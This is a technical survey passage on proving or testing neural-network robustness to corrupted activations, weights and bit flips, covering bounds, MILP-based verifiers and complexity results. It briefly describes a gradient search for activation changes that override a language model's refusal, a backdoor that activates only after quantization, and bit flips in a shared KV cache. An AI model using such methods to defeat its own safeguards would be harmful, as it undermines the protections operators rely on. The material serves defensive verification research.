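| All ten digits | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
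| Clothing, full transformer block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |

The digit figures cover only correctly classified images, whereas the clothing figures count misclassified images as failures and combine the new bound with CROWN. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute the remaining slack partly to treating the scores as independent of one another and of the values, although all of them depend on the same input.

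Transformers usually also contain normalization layers, which subtract the average of a list of numbers and divide by its standard deviation. In a list of 512 numbers of size around 1, changing one to 1,000 raises the standard deviation to about 44. The division then reduces the corrupted number to about 23, but it also shrinks all the others by a factor of about 44. A verifier has to allow for every possible divisor, and its bounds become very wide if the divisor can be close to 0. The six-layer models of Liu and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the division, and those of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi have a single block and no normalization.

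These models are far smaller than those used in chatbots. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note that existing guarantees for chatbot-sized models cover things such as a filter placed around the model, the rate of failure over a distribution of prompts, or a monitor that checks the model's actions. None of them bounds the effect of a corrupted activation inside the model.

### Searching for harmful activations with gradients

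When no proof is possible, an analyst can search for a harmful change to the activations by following the gradient of the margin. In the small network, the margin falls fastest if h1 rises by 13 units for each unit that h2 falls. Moving in that direction from (0, 1) produces a tie at a distance of 0.077, which equals the exact limit. In a deeper network, the gradient changes along the way, so the search takes many small steps and may miss the nearest failure.

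The largest safe change is at least as large as the one a verifier has proved safe and smaller than any harmful one a search has found. In tests by Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi on synthetic attention problems with 128 tokens, the strongest attack left an average margin of about 0.01, while the verifier could guarantee only −0.53. Most of this gap could come from a loose proof or a weak attack, and the tests can't distinguish the two.

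In a language model, the same search can look for a change to internal activations that overrides a refusal. If the search finds one, the later layers can still produce the harmful reply from activations close to the original ones, but there may be no prompt or hardware fault that produces those activations.

### Corruption of the key-value cache

The key-value cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. An error in a stored value changes the attention layer's output by the error times the token's attention weight, so a huge error can have a huge effect. An error in a key changes only the attention weights, so the output is still a weighted average of intact values unless the arithmetic produces "not a number".

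Many services keep one copy of the cache for a prompt prefix that several requests share, such as the operator's standing instructions. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) points out that a single bit flip in that copy silently affects every request that reads the corrupted block, but not requests with other prefixes. The paper proposes a checksum, verified by the server when it schedules requests, that detects any single-bit error and limits the damage to one batch.

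In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) measured how often such flips lead to wrong answers. They flipped either the sign bit or the top mantissa bit of a number in a shared block in Qwen3-8B. The mantissa flip changes a number by at most half its size. Among the replies it altered, 2.3% went from right to wrong on a programming test, compared with 59% on trivia questions. The figures for the sign bit were 1.9% and 60%. Counting any change in the text as a successful attack would therefore greatly overstate the harm to code. Most of the harm occurred on requests that the model sometimes got wrong even without a flip, so the result depends heavily on which requests the analyst tests.

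### How large a change is worth testing

A large enough change to the activations can produce any output, so it is useful to compare the size of a corruption with the distance between the activations for different inputs. In the small network, the input (−1, 1) gives hidden values of (0.4, 0.4), which the intact network assigns to class 2. These values are about 0.72 away from those for (1, 1). A corruption of that size can turn the activations for (1, 1) into those for (−1, 1), and the later layers should then output class 2. A failure at 0.08 is more informative because a corruption that small cannot replace one input's activations with the other's.

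The total possible change also grows with the number of values. If each of 4,096 activations can move by up to 0.01, the whole list can move by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.64, so giving only the limit per value can make a large change look small.

For hardware faults, the number format determines which changes are possible. Suppose the hidden values 0 and 1 are 32-bit floats, which gives 64 possible single-bit flips. Of these, 51 change a value by less than 0.077, so the bound proves them harmless together. The other 13 have to be tested individually, and three of them are critical. Flipping the top exponent bit of the 0 turns it into 2, and the network predicts class 2. Flipping the sign bit of the 1 turns it into −1, with the same result. Flipping the top exponent bit of the 1 gives infinity, which the network multiplies by an output weight of 0, so the score for class 1 becomes "not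 a number".

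## Bounding the effect of corrupted weights

When only activations are corrupted, the later layers apply known weights to uncertain activations. If the weights are uncertain too, each layer multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain activations, and the errors compound. For example, in a chain of ten one-neuron layers where the input and every weight are 1, the output lies between 0.9 and 1.1 if one weight can be off by 10%, and between 0.35 and 2.59 if all ten can.

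An analyst can treat each weight as an extra input to the network, with its own interval. Linear relaxation then needs a rule for products, as it does for attention scores. If a weight w is never below w₀ and an activation h is never below h₀, then (w − w₀)(h − h₀) cannot be negative, so

w·h ≥ w₀h + h₀w − w₀h₀

The right-hand side falls short of the true value by (w − w₀)(h − h₀), which is at most the product of the two interval widths. Halving both widths quarters the largest possible error, so the rule is much more accurate for small weight changes than for large ones.

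### Letting all eight weights move

Suppose each of the eight integers in the small network can move by up to d steps, where d need not be a whole number. One step equals 0.1 in the hidden layer and 1/7 in the output layer. For the input (1, 1), the sum at hidden neuron 1 before ReLU is at most −1 + 0.2d, so the neuron's output stays at 0 as long as d is below 5. The value of hidden neuron 2, h2, lies between 1 − 0.2d and 1 + 0.2d.

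One approach is to bound the two outputs separately. Output 1 is h2 times a weight that can fall to −d/7, so its lowest value is −d(1 + 0.2d)/7. Output 2 is h2 times a weight that can rise to −(1 − d)/7, so for d below 1 its highest value is −(1 − d)(1 − 0.2d)/7. The lowest value of output 1 is greater than the highest value of output 2 when d is below 5/11, or about 0.45.

This calculation is too conservative because it uses the highest h2 for one output and the lowest for the other, although h2 has the same value in both. The margin is h2 times the difference between the two weights, and that difference is at least (1 − 2d)/7. Bounding the margin directly therefore proves safety for every d below 1/2. No method can extend this range, because at d = 1/2 both weights can become −1/14, which makes the outputs tie.

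The gap widens if the claim covers a region of inputs. If both inputs can be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, the true limit is still 1/2, but separate bounds prove safety only up to about 0.31 because h2 now varies more.

### Certified sizes for one layer

In 2020, Weng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, calculated how far a network's weights can move before its answer might change. They let every weight in one layer change by up to ε. The layers before it are intact, so the activations z that enter the layer are known, and no neuron's sum can change by more than ε‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the activations. Linear relaxation carries this uncertainty through the later layers. The highest possible score for class j is then

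(a constant) + (the slopes Λⱼ applied to the layer's original sums) + ε · ‖Λⱼ‖₁ · ‖z‖₁

where Λⱼ lists how strongly the bound depends on each sum in the changed layer. The formula for the lowest score subtracts a similar last term. A binary search finds the largest ε for which the correct class's lowest score is above every rival's highest. Because this test bounds the scores separately, it can lose precision in the same way as the 5/11 calculation.

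If several layers change, the method switches to intervals. Suppose the activations entering a layer have midpoints m and half-widths r. A neuron with weights w and bias b then has a sum that differs from w·m + b by at most

|w|·r + ε‖m‖₁ + ε‖r‖₁

The last term is the product of the two uncertainties. The paper prints the lower limit with ε‖m‖₁ added, but it must be subtracted for the bound to be sound.

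Weng and colleagues compared their certified sizes with an attack on fully connected networks of ten layers. The attack changes one layer so that chosen images are misclassified while the answers for other images stay the same. Two of their four datasets gave these results:

| Layer changed | Digits: proved safe | Digits: attack | Photographs: proved safe | Photographs: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
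| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.15 |

In the last layer, the method finds the exact smallest harmful ε for one image, which is the margin divided by 2‖z‖₁. The ninefold gap for digits in layer 10 must therefore come from the comparison, probably because the attack has to change several answers while leaving the rest unchanged, which is harder. In layer 7 the gap is 21,000-fold. If this added difficulty accounts for a factor of nine there as well, a gap of more than 2,000-fold remains.

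Weng and colleagues attribute the small certified sizes in earlier layers to approximations that loosen with depth, but they also take the small sizes as a sign that earlier layers are easier to attack. The attack results only weakly support this second explanation. Between layers 10 and 7, the change needed for the attack on digits fell by less than half, while the certified size fell by a factor of about 4,000.

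### Adding up the worst error

It is possible to skip the relaxation and track only the largest error. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, start from the same limit of ε‖z‖₁ on the error in each sum. ReLU cannot enlarge an error. Each later hidden layer multiplies it by at most the layer's largest row sum, which is the largest total of absolute weights feeding any one neuron. If the two classes have output weights a and b, the margin changes by at most

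ε · ‖z‖₁ · (product of the row sums) · ‖a − b‖₁

If only the last layer changes, the bound is 2ε‖z‖₁. If several layers change, the bound adds one term per layer and replaces the incoming activations with the largest that the earlier changes could produce. The proof assumes that the activation function never returns a negative number, never decreases and never enlarges the difference between two inputs. ReLU meets all three conditions.

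The formula takes little more computation than one run of the network, but it multiplies the row sums across layers, so with row sums of 3, an error can grow 729-fold over six layers. The next table gives the largest d, in steps, up to which each method proves the small network safe for the input (1, 1).

| Method | All eight weights | Hidden weights only | Output weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
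| Largest error, as in Tsai and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Bounds of Weng and colleagues, with the sign corrected | 0.42 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Exact interval for each output | 0.45 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Interval for the margin (the true limit) | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

For the hidden weights, the largest-error bound is 14 times too small. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from hidden neuron 1. ReLU keeps this neuron at 0, but the formula still counts the neuron's possible error.

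Tsai and colleagues describe their analysis as tight and give conditions under which the worst case can occur, such as equal row sums in the middle layer and output weights that are all larger for one class than for the other. Trained networks are unlikely to meet these conditions. Evans and Tanner call the bounds pessimistic but don't measure how pessimistic they are.

The bound may be more useful as a training penalty than as a certificate. Tsai and colleagues trained a four-layer digit network with this penalty and another on large row sums. They tested it against 200-step gradient attacks on the weights, over a range of attack sizes. The area under the curve of accuracy against attack size was about twice that of an ordinarily trained network.

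### The shortest distance to a wrong answer

Another approach limits the Euclidean distance that all the weights move together. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which is the largest possible ratio between the change in the scores and the change in the weights. If an input has margin γ, Evans and Tanner prove that no weight change shorter than

γ / (√2 · L)

can alter the answer. The √2 appears because the cheapest way to close the margin is to lower the correct score by γ/2 and raise the rival's by γ/2, which moves the scores a distance of γ/√2. The result holds for any architecture and for changes in any number of layers.

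If only the output weights of the small network can change, L is the length of the hidden values (0, 1), which is 1. The formula then gives 1/(7√2), or about 0.10, which is exactly the distance to the nearest tie. If only the hidden weights can change, a safe value of L is the length of the input, √2, times 1.32, the most that the output layer can stretch a change in the hidden values. The formula then gives 0.054, although the nearest tie is at 0.71. As before, most of this gap comes from counting a neuron that is switched off.

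L is hard to find in a large network. Evans and Tanner estimate it from the gradient at the current weights, which can make a network look safer than it is. Suppose only the two weights into hidden neuron 1 can change. The neuron is off for the input (1, 1), so small changes in these weights have no effect, the estimated L is 0, and every change counts as safe under the formula. Yet flipping the sign bits of both weights makes class 2 win, as the enumeration of pairs showed.

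Evans and Tanner tested the estimate on one image and a version of ResNet18, an image network, that an attacker had trained to misbehave after pruning (setting the smallest weights to zero). The margin was 2.55 and the estimated L about 564, so the formula gives a safe distance of 0.0032. Pruning 10% of the weights moved them by 0.0020, and the answer stayed the same. It also stayed the same at 16% pruning, a distance of 0.073, and first changed at 17%, a distance of 0.091. The answer held at more than 20 times the calculated distance, but this doesn't measure how loose the formula is, because pruning need not move the weights in the most harmful direction. Evans and Tanner call the threshold provable under their assumptions, but because L is only estimated, it is safer to treat the threshold as a prediction.

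Their exact formula for changes in a single layer gave values closer to those found by search. The test network had five layers and classified points in a plane. In the fourth layer, the formula gave a minimum change of 0.104, and a search by training found a successful change of 0.110. In the second layer, the figures were 0.198 and 0.654. The formula gives the smallest change that produces one chosen set of scores, so outside the last layer, a smaller change might cause a wrong answer by producing different scores.

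For Phi-2, a language model from Microsoft, Evans and Tanner replaced the exact formula with a gradient approximation. They used it to estimate how far they could reduce the rank of weight matrices (the number of independent directions in which a matrix acts) without changing the outputs on the samples they considered. The approximation suggested that the rank could fall from 2,560 to about 1,900, while the estimate based on L allowed a reduction only to about 2,100. They describe the approximation as a tool for sensitivity analysis and do not offer it as a formal certificate.

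### Why a bit flip falls outside these bounds

When all eight weights of the small network can move, the true limit is half a step. Every bit flip moves an integer by at least one whole step, so we can't use the bound to show that any of the 32 single flips is harmless, although 30 of them are. Raising d doesn't help, because a flip in the leading bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by 128 steps, and a bound that lets every weight move that far also allows corruptions that change the sign of every weight. A flip in a leading exponent bit of a floating-point weight is even worse, because the interval would have to include 38-digit numbers.

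The term ‖z‖₁ accounts for much of the mismatch. If every weight into a neuron can change by ε, the errors from all the incoming activations add up. If only one weight changes, its error is multiplied by just one activation, so the largest single activation can replace ‖z‖₁ in the bound. With 1,000 activations of equal size, the same proof then allows that weight to change 1,000 times as much. One version of Weng and colleagues' theorem limits the total change in each neuron's weights and uses the largest activation, but it still allows such a change in every neuron of the layer at once.

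For single flips, it is better to compute one bound per weight, using an interval that spans that weight's flipped values and keeping the other weights fixed. In the small network, this proves six of the eight weights safe for the input (1, 1), which covers 24 flips. The eight flips in the other two weights still need testing. For a single input, trying every flip is just as easy, but for an input region, one bound per weight replaces four separate proofs in this network.

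### Rounding, drift and many small faults

Quantization moves each weight by up to half a step, and a uniform bound covers this kind of change. In the small network, the proof for d below 1/2 applies to every full-precision network that rounds to the same eight integers with the same scales. All of these networks assign (1, 1) to class 1, except that a tie can occur if both output weights from hidden neuron 2 lie exactly halfway between steps. Bounding the outputs separately can't prove this, because its guarantee stops at d = 0.45.

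Rounding can be dangerous if an attacker trained the network. Evans and Tanner reproduced an attack in which a backdoor stays inactive until the weights are quantized. In ResNet18, the trigger worked on 24% of images at full precision and on 99.6% with 8-bit weights, while accuracy on clean images barely changed. VGG16, trained on the same photographs, showed no effect at 8 bits, but at 4 bits the trigger worked on 90% of images. Testing the full-precision network would miss the problem. If the quantized network already exists and the inputs to check are listed, running the network on them is simpler and more exact than any bound. A bound is useful when the claim covers a whole input region or the final rounding is not yet known.

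Most of the certified sizes from 2020 are too small to cover 8-bit rounding. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5, this rounding moves weights by up to 0.002. That is below the certified size of 0.0083 for layer 10 of the digit network, but 1,000 times the certified size for layer 7. Layer 7 would need about 18 bits per weight to bring the rounding error down to its certified size.

Weng and colleagues instead used certified sizes as limits on how far quantization could move each layer's weights. This raised the accuracy of an eight-layer network on photographs of house numbers by around 10%, but it doesn't guarantee that quantization leaves the network's answers unchanged. They usually set the limit at the median of the certified sizes for 100 training images, so it was too large for about half of those images. Each limit also assumes that only one layer changes, whereas quantization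 changes them all. Suppose two consecutive layers each have a single weight of 1, and the answer changes if the product of the weights falls below 0.5. Either weight can safely fall to 0.6 alone, but if both do, the product is 0.36.

A uniform bound also suits drift in analog chips, but it is calculated for the case where every error is in the most harmful direction, so it can greatly overestimate the effect of random drift. In a last layer with 1,000 activations of 1, errors of size ε can change the margin by at most 2,000ε. If the signs of the errors are random and independent, the typical change is about 45ε.

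A uniform bound can also cover combinations of small faults too numerous to enumerate. In the small network, all four hidden weights can move by almost 5 steps at once without harm, and flipping any one of a weight's three lowest bits moves it by at most 4. One calculation therefore rules out harm from all 255 ways to make such a flip in one or more of these weights. In a network with 8,280 weights of 8 bits, flipping either or both of the two lowest bits moves a weight by at most 3 steps. A proof for d = 3 would cover every pattern of such flips across the network, and the number of patterns has 4,986 digits.

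## Deciding exactly whether a harmful bit flip exists

A separate bound for each weight often proves that no flip in that weight can do harm. When the bound fails to prove this, the analyst can't tell whether a harmful flip exists or the bound is just too loose. Zhang and colleagues' tool, BFAVerifier, first bounds the effect of bit flips in each weight and bias, then passes the ones it can't prove safe to a solver that gives an exact answer. The user supplies the network, an input region, the correct class for that region, and the largest number of bits, n, that may flip. The tool allows only one corrupted weight or bias at a time.

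### Bounding all the flips of a weight at once

BFAVerifier uses the one-weight intervals described in the previous section. It replaces a weight with an unknown w between a and b, the smallest and largest values that the allowed flips can produce. SymPoly, which extends DeepPoly to networks with unknown weights, then propagates the bounds through the layers.

DeepPoly encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, whereas SymPoly has to enclose w times the ReLU. ReLU never returns a negative number, so the product is smallest when w = a and largest when w = b. The signs of a and b determine which line gives a valid bound:

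| Limits of w | Lower bound on w × ReLU | Upper bound on w × ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is negative | a × lower line | b × upper line |
| Neither is positive | a × upper line | b × lower line |
| a is negative, b is positive | a × upper line | b × upper line |

The last row gives the loosest bounds. An unknown bias is simpler because it only shifts the neuron's sum. Weights in the first layer need a separate rule because an input can be negative.

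BFAVerifier avoids the last row by splitting the interval at zero. In the small network, the output weight is stored as −1, and one flip can change it to 7, −5, −3 or −2. A single interval covering all five values runs from −5 to 7. For the input (1, 1), the margin of class 1 is the negative of this weight's value in use, so the single interval gives a margin between −1 and 5/7, which doesn't show that any of the flips is harmless. After the split, one interval runs from −5 to −1 and the other contains only 7. The margin is at least 1/7 on the first interval, so one calculation shows that three flips are harmless. For the flip to 7, the margin is −1.

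If an interval fails, the tool splits it at the midpoint and tries each half. If the interval from −5 to −1 had failed, the tool would have split it into −5 to −3 and −2 to −1. It keeps halving until it has proved every piece safe or a piece with only one value fails. The value 7 can't be divided, so BFAVerifier marks this weight as unknown and goes on to the next.

Halving works when the bound fails only because the interval is wide. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.1 plus the output of one ReLU, and the sum entering that ReLU runs from −0.3 to 0.5 as the weight moves across its interval. DeepPoly's lower line for the ReLU is either 0 or the sum itself, whichever leaves less area between the lower and upper lines. Here it uses the sum, so its lower bound on the lead is −0.2. After halving, the sum runs from −0.3 to 0.1 in one half and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the other. In the first half DeepPoly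 uses 0, so the lead is at least 0.1. In the second half the ReLU passes the sum through unchanged, so the lead is at least 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues compared BFAVerifier's first stage with the enumeration of DeepPoly proofs described earlier, on the same sample of weights and biases from 28 digit-recognition networks. The first stage took 14.8 GPU-hours for the 8-bit networks and 14.2 for the 4-bit ones, while the enumeration took 488.2 and 72.9.

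The saving comes from the smaller number of runs. SymPoly does one run on each side of zero for each of the three flip limits, so it needs six runs per 8-bit parameter instead of 206, or about 34 times fewer. This is close to the measured ratio of 35 without halving.

The faster method lost almost no precision. Rounded to two decimal places, it cleared 100% of the parameters that the enumeration cleared, plus a few more. Without halving, it would have missed up to 0.59% of the parameters.

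### From undecided weights to an exact answer

Suppose the claim covers every input to the small network with both numbers between 0.5 and 1, and the attacker can flip one bit. The first stage clears four of the eight weights. Each of the other four has one flip that the bounds can't clear:

| Weight | Flip | Worst result in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron 1, from input 2 | −3 to 5 | Class 2 wins for some inputs, such as (0.5, 1) |
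| Hidden neuron 2, from input 1 | 3 to −5 | The classes tie for some inputs, such as (1, 0.5) |
| Output 1, from hidden neuron 2 | 0 to −8 | Class 2 wins for every input |
| Output 2, from hidden neuron 2 | −1 to 7 | Class 2 wins for every input |

The second row is a false alarm. With this flip, the sum at hidden neuron 2 ranges from −0.15 to 0.45, and DeepPoly uses the sum itself as the lower bound on the neuron's output. This bound allows an output of −0.15, which would make the margin negative. But ReLU never outputs less than 0, so the worst case is a tie, and class 1 still wins because Zhang and colleagues break ties in favor of the class with the lower number.

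To separate real attacks from false alarms, BFAVerifier writes the problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The general-purpose solver Gurobi then either finds values that satisfy every constraint or proves that there are none. Any solution contains a harmful flip and an input on which it works.

The program has a yes-or-no variable δ, equal to 0 or 1, for every allowed corruption of every undecided weight. If weight i has the stored value wᵢ, and its possible corrupted values are wᵢ₁, wᵢ₂ and so on, the constraints are

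value of weight i = wᵢ + (wᵢ₁ − wᵢ)δᵢ₁ + (wᵢ₂ − wᵢ)δᵢ₂ + …

sum of all the δs, over all undecided weights = 1

For the weight stored as −1, the first line becomes −1 + 8δ₁ − 4δ₂ − 2δ₃ − δ₄. Setting δ₁ to 1 and the others to 0 gives 7. All 16 δs in this example must add up to exactly 1, so every solution flips one bit of one weight. This excludes the intact network, which the analyst has to verify separately first.

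The network multiplies this weight by an activation h, which is also unknown because it depends on the input. The result contains products such as δh, and a linear program can't contain a product of two unknowns. Zhang and colleagues do not spell out how they deal with this, but there is a standard method. If h lies between 0 and a known limit U, the analyst replaces δh with a new variable p and adds four inequalities:

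0 ≤ p ≤ Uδ

h − U(1 − δ) ≤ p ≤ h

When δ is 0, the first line forces p to be 0. When δ is 1, the second line forces p to equal h. In both cases p is exactly δh, so the program loses no precision. This requires δ to be either 0 or 1. If δ could be 1/2, then with h = 1/2 and U = 1 the inequalities would allow p to be anything from 0 to 1/2, although the true product is 1/4.

A ReLU also needs a yes-or-no variable, s, if its input sum z has a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. Its output y then satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ us and y ≤ z − l(1 − s), which give y = z when s is 1 and y = 0 when s is 0. Tighter bounds make the program smaller by showing that more inputs can't change sign, since those ReLUs don't need the variable. The last group of constraints requires at least one rival class to score higher than the correct class, or to tie with it if the rival has the lower class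 number. Solvers allow a small numerical tolerance, so a verdict that depends on a near-tie needs a separate check.

In the example, the solver might return the flip from −1 to 7 and the input (1, 1). It stops after finding one solution, so an analyst who wants the full list can set that flip's δ to 0 and run the solver again. After finding three harmful flips, the solver would report that no more solutions exist, which proves that the other 29 flips, including the false alarm, are harmless throughout the region.

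An 8-bit weight with up to four flipped bits can take 162 corrupted values, so each undecided weight adds 162 variables. An alternative would be to use one variable per bit, plus one for whether the attacker chose this weight. Nine variables are enough because, in two's complement, flipping a bit adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the other bits. Fewer variables don't always make a solver faster, so an analyst would have to try both versions.

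### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested the complete tool on networks that recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images, and on networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu chooses between "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

The 45 ACAS Xu networks each have six hidden layers of 50 neurons. DeepPoly could prove few of the system's safety properties for the original networks, even without bit flips, so the researchers used retrained versions and kept the 55 combinations of network and property that DeepPoly could prove.

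For each digit network, they made three regions from each of 20 images. One region was the image alone, and the other two let every pixel vary by up to 2 and 4 levels respectively, presumably on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Before any flip, every network classified all inputs in its regions correctly. Each task allowed up to one, two or four flips in a single parameter and had a one-hour limit.

| Networks | Region | Proved safe | Harmful flip found | Timed out |
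|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six small digit networks, 8 bits, one flip | Single images | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, 8 bits | Whole safety properties | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Two larger digit networks, 4 and 8 bits | Single images | 239 | 1 | 0 |
| Two larger digit networks, 4 and 8 bits | Pixels vary by 2 | 232 | 8 | 0 |
| Two larger digit networks, 4 and 8 bits | Pixels vary by 4 | 141 | 11 | 88 |

The small digit networks have three or five hidden layers of 10, 30 or 50 neurons. The paper states that BFAVerifier verified the absence of bit-flip attacks for all 2,160 tasks on networks of this size. The available detailed results cover the 120 tasks in the first row. The tool reached a verdict on all of them but found a harmful flip in more than half. For three of the six networks, a single flip could change the answer for every one of the 20 images. "Solved" in this paper means that the tool reached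 a verdict, which may be that the network is unsafe.

The totals make the ACAS Xu results look better than they are, because 13 of the 14 proofs concern one property, which requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away. The remaining properties concern an aircraft that is directly ahead or approaching from nearby. For these, BFAVerifier found a harmful corruption in 120 of 123 tasks, proved one safe and ran out of time on two.

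These networks failed even though the first stage cleared nearly all their parameters, an average of 98.0% to 99.9% depending on the property. With five inputs and five outputs, such a network has about 13,000 parameters, so clearing 98% leaves about 270 undecided. An attacker needs only one harmful flip among them. Clearing the rest still helps a defender, who can then put integrity checks on only the undecided parameters. This protects against every attack in the corruption model, because the undecided parameters include all the vulnerable ones.

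When Zhang and colleagues gave the solver up to four hours on the larger digit networks, it finished more tasks, and the number of proofs of safety grew more than the number of harmful flips. A timeout therefore isn't evidence that a network is unsafe, but an analyst who needs a guarantee still has to treat an unfinished task as unsafe.

The paper concludes that larger networks seem more robust, which fits the contrast between the first and third rows of the table. The evidence is weaker than it looks because, according to the paper's captions, the researchers quantized the small networks during training and the large ones afterwards, so size is not the only difference. Also, among the small networks, the one with five layers of 30 neurons withstood every single bit flip on all 20 images, while the one with five layers of 50 failed on all 20.

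The finding that 4-bit networks are more robust than 8-bit ones is also uncertain. In the two larger digit networks, BFAVerifier found harmful flips in 7 of 360 tasks at 4 bits and 13 of 360 at 8 bits. But across all 28 digit networks, the first stage cleared slightly fewer parameters at 4 bits. For single images and one flip, it cleared 98.55% at 4 bits and 99.03% at 8 bits.

Zhang and colleagues also counted the undecided parameters in each layer. They found relatively more in the early layers of the ACAS Xu networks and in the middle layers of the small digit networks, and suggest protecting those layers first. They attribute the ACAS Xu pattern to the early layers' role in extracting features. Another possible cause is that the bounds for an early weight pass through more layers and so become looser. Counting only the harmful flips that the solver confirmed would help distinguish the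 two explanations.

### How large a network it can handle

The largest network in the experiments has five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and about 6.1 million parameters. For this network, the paper reports only first-stage results on a sample of 1,110 parameters, pooled with the results for the other 27 networks. The sample covers about one parameter in 5,500, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network is safe on any image.

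The largest network with exact verdicts has five hidden layers of 100 neurons, or about 130,000 parameters. On it, BFAVerifier proved that no harmful flip exists in 296 of 360 tasks, found one in 10 and ran out of time on 54. For the network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the paper lists all 360 tasks as solved, but the same table row lists 34 timeouts, and its proofs and harmful flips add up to 326.

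When pixels could vary, the first stage took about 34 minutes per task on these two networks, or 17 milliseconds per parameter. At that rate, a language model with 7 billion weights would take nearly four years on one graphics card. The actual time would be far longer, because each analysis has to carry bounds through the whole network, and a language model is a much larger network.

The advantage over simple enumeration is also small when the region is a single image. On the smallest network, the first stage took 30 seconds. Trying every single-bit flip would take about a minute, as estimated earlier, and would also list the critical bits. BFAVerifier is more useful for larger regions, where running the network can't cover every input.

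Allowing two corrupted weights would require few changes to the MILP. The δs would have to add up to at most 2 overall and at most 1 for each weight. The first stage would be harder to extend, because it would have to bound every pair of weights. The smallest digit network has 34 million pairs, so if each pair took twice as long as a single weight does now, the first stage would take about 70 hours for one image. For the network with 130,000 parameters and varying pixels, the same estimate gives about nine years. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to group pairs so that one bound covers many of them.

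### Other networks and other solvers

BFAVerifier's exact stage relies on ReLU consisting of two straight pieces. Some networks instead use smooth curves such as the sigmoid or tanh, which a linear program can only approximate. For these networks the tool runs only the first stage, so it can prove safety but can't confirm an attack. It proved safety in 347 of 360 tasks for a sigmoid network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, and in 311 of 360 for a similar tanh network.

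In a convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every part of an image, a corrupted weight changes many products at once. Zhang and colleagues show how to rewrite a convolutional layer as an ordinary one in which all copies of the corrupted weight share one unknown. The number of corruptions stays the same, but the bounds become looser because every copy adds an approximation. Their experiments don't include a convolutional network. For networks with floating-point weights, they recommend looking for attacks instead of attempting a proof, because almost all of these networks are vulnerable.

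Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) are an alternative to MILP. They decide whether a formula that combines yes-or-no logic with arithmetic can be satisfied. The ACAS Xu networks and properties became a standard test through Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks. Some SMT solvers can also treat each number as a fixed-length string of bits. A corruption is then an unknown string, called a mask, with a 1 in every position to flip. Applying the mask 1000 to 1111 flips the first bit and gives 0111, which is the harmful change from −1 to 7. The limit on flips becomes a limit on the number of 1s in the mask, and the solver can search for the mask and the input together.

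Working with bits lets the solver reproduce integer rounding and overflow exactly. This matters for networks that also store their activations as integers, which BFAVerifier doesn't cover. The drawback is the size of the formula. Multiplying two unknown 8-bit numbers involves 64 single-bit products, which the solver must then add up, and even the smallest digit network performs thousands of multiplications. Zhang and colleagues note that exact constraint solvers often scale poorly. The verifiers they cite for fully integer networks mainly test changes to the input, with the weights fixed.

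### Why the problem is hard

One run of the network is enough to check a claimed harmful flip, so deciding whether one exists is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that can be checked quickly. Proving that no harmful flip exists is the complementary problem and belongs to co-NP, where the "no" answers have such evidence. Nobody knows a form of evidence for safety that is always short and quick to check.

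Zhang and colleagues state in their theorem that the safety question is NP-complete, but their proof guesses a flip and an input that violates the property, which is a method for deciding whether a harmful flip exists. The difference matters to someone who receives a verdict, because they can confirm a harmful flip without trusting the tool, whereas a verdict of "safe" depends on the bounds, the encoding and the solver all being correct.

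The proof that flips don't make verification easier places several copies of a network side by side and requires only one of them to give the right answer. An attacker who can alter m weights can damage at most m copies, so with m + 1 copies at least one is always intact. The combined network therefore withstands the flips exactly when the original network is right on its whole region, and deciding that is already co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. The paper uses n + 1 copies, where n is the number of flips per weight, which is too few if the attacker can alter more than n weights.

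When one weight is corrupted, the problem is hard because the check must cover a region of inputs. For a single input, the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

The problem can become harder still if weights vary over continuous intervals, as they do under analog drift. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that for ReLU networks with such weights, deciding whether the output stays safe for all allowed weights and inputs is complete for the universal theory of the reals. This means the question is among the hardest in the class of problems that ask whether a condition made of polynomial equations and inequalities holds for all real numbers. The class is at least as hard as co-NP, and most researchers believe it is harder.

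A related question is whether any allowed weights and input produce a given kind of output. If the weights are known and the neurons only multiply and add, a computer can answer it efficiently. If each weight can instead take any value in an interval, Wurm shows that the question is complete for the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a polynomial system has a real solution, even without ReLUs. It stays this hard when the intervals narrow as the network grows, as long as they shrink no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

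The cause is multiplication by unknown weights. Multiplying an unknown activation by a known weight gives a linear constraint, but if the weight is also unknown, the result is a product of two unknowns, which later layers multiply by further unknowns. Suppose that two successive neurons use the same unknown weight w and the input is 1. The output is w², which can equal 2 exactly when the interval allowed for w contains a square root of 2. After ten such layers, the output is w¹⁰. Larger networks can combine such products and sums into complicated polynomial systems.

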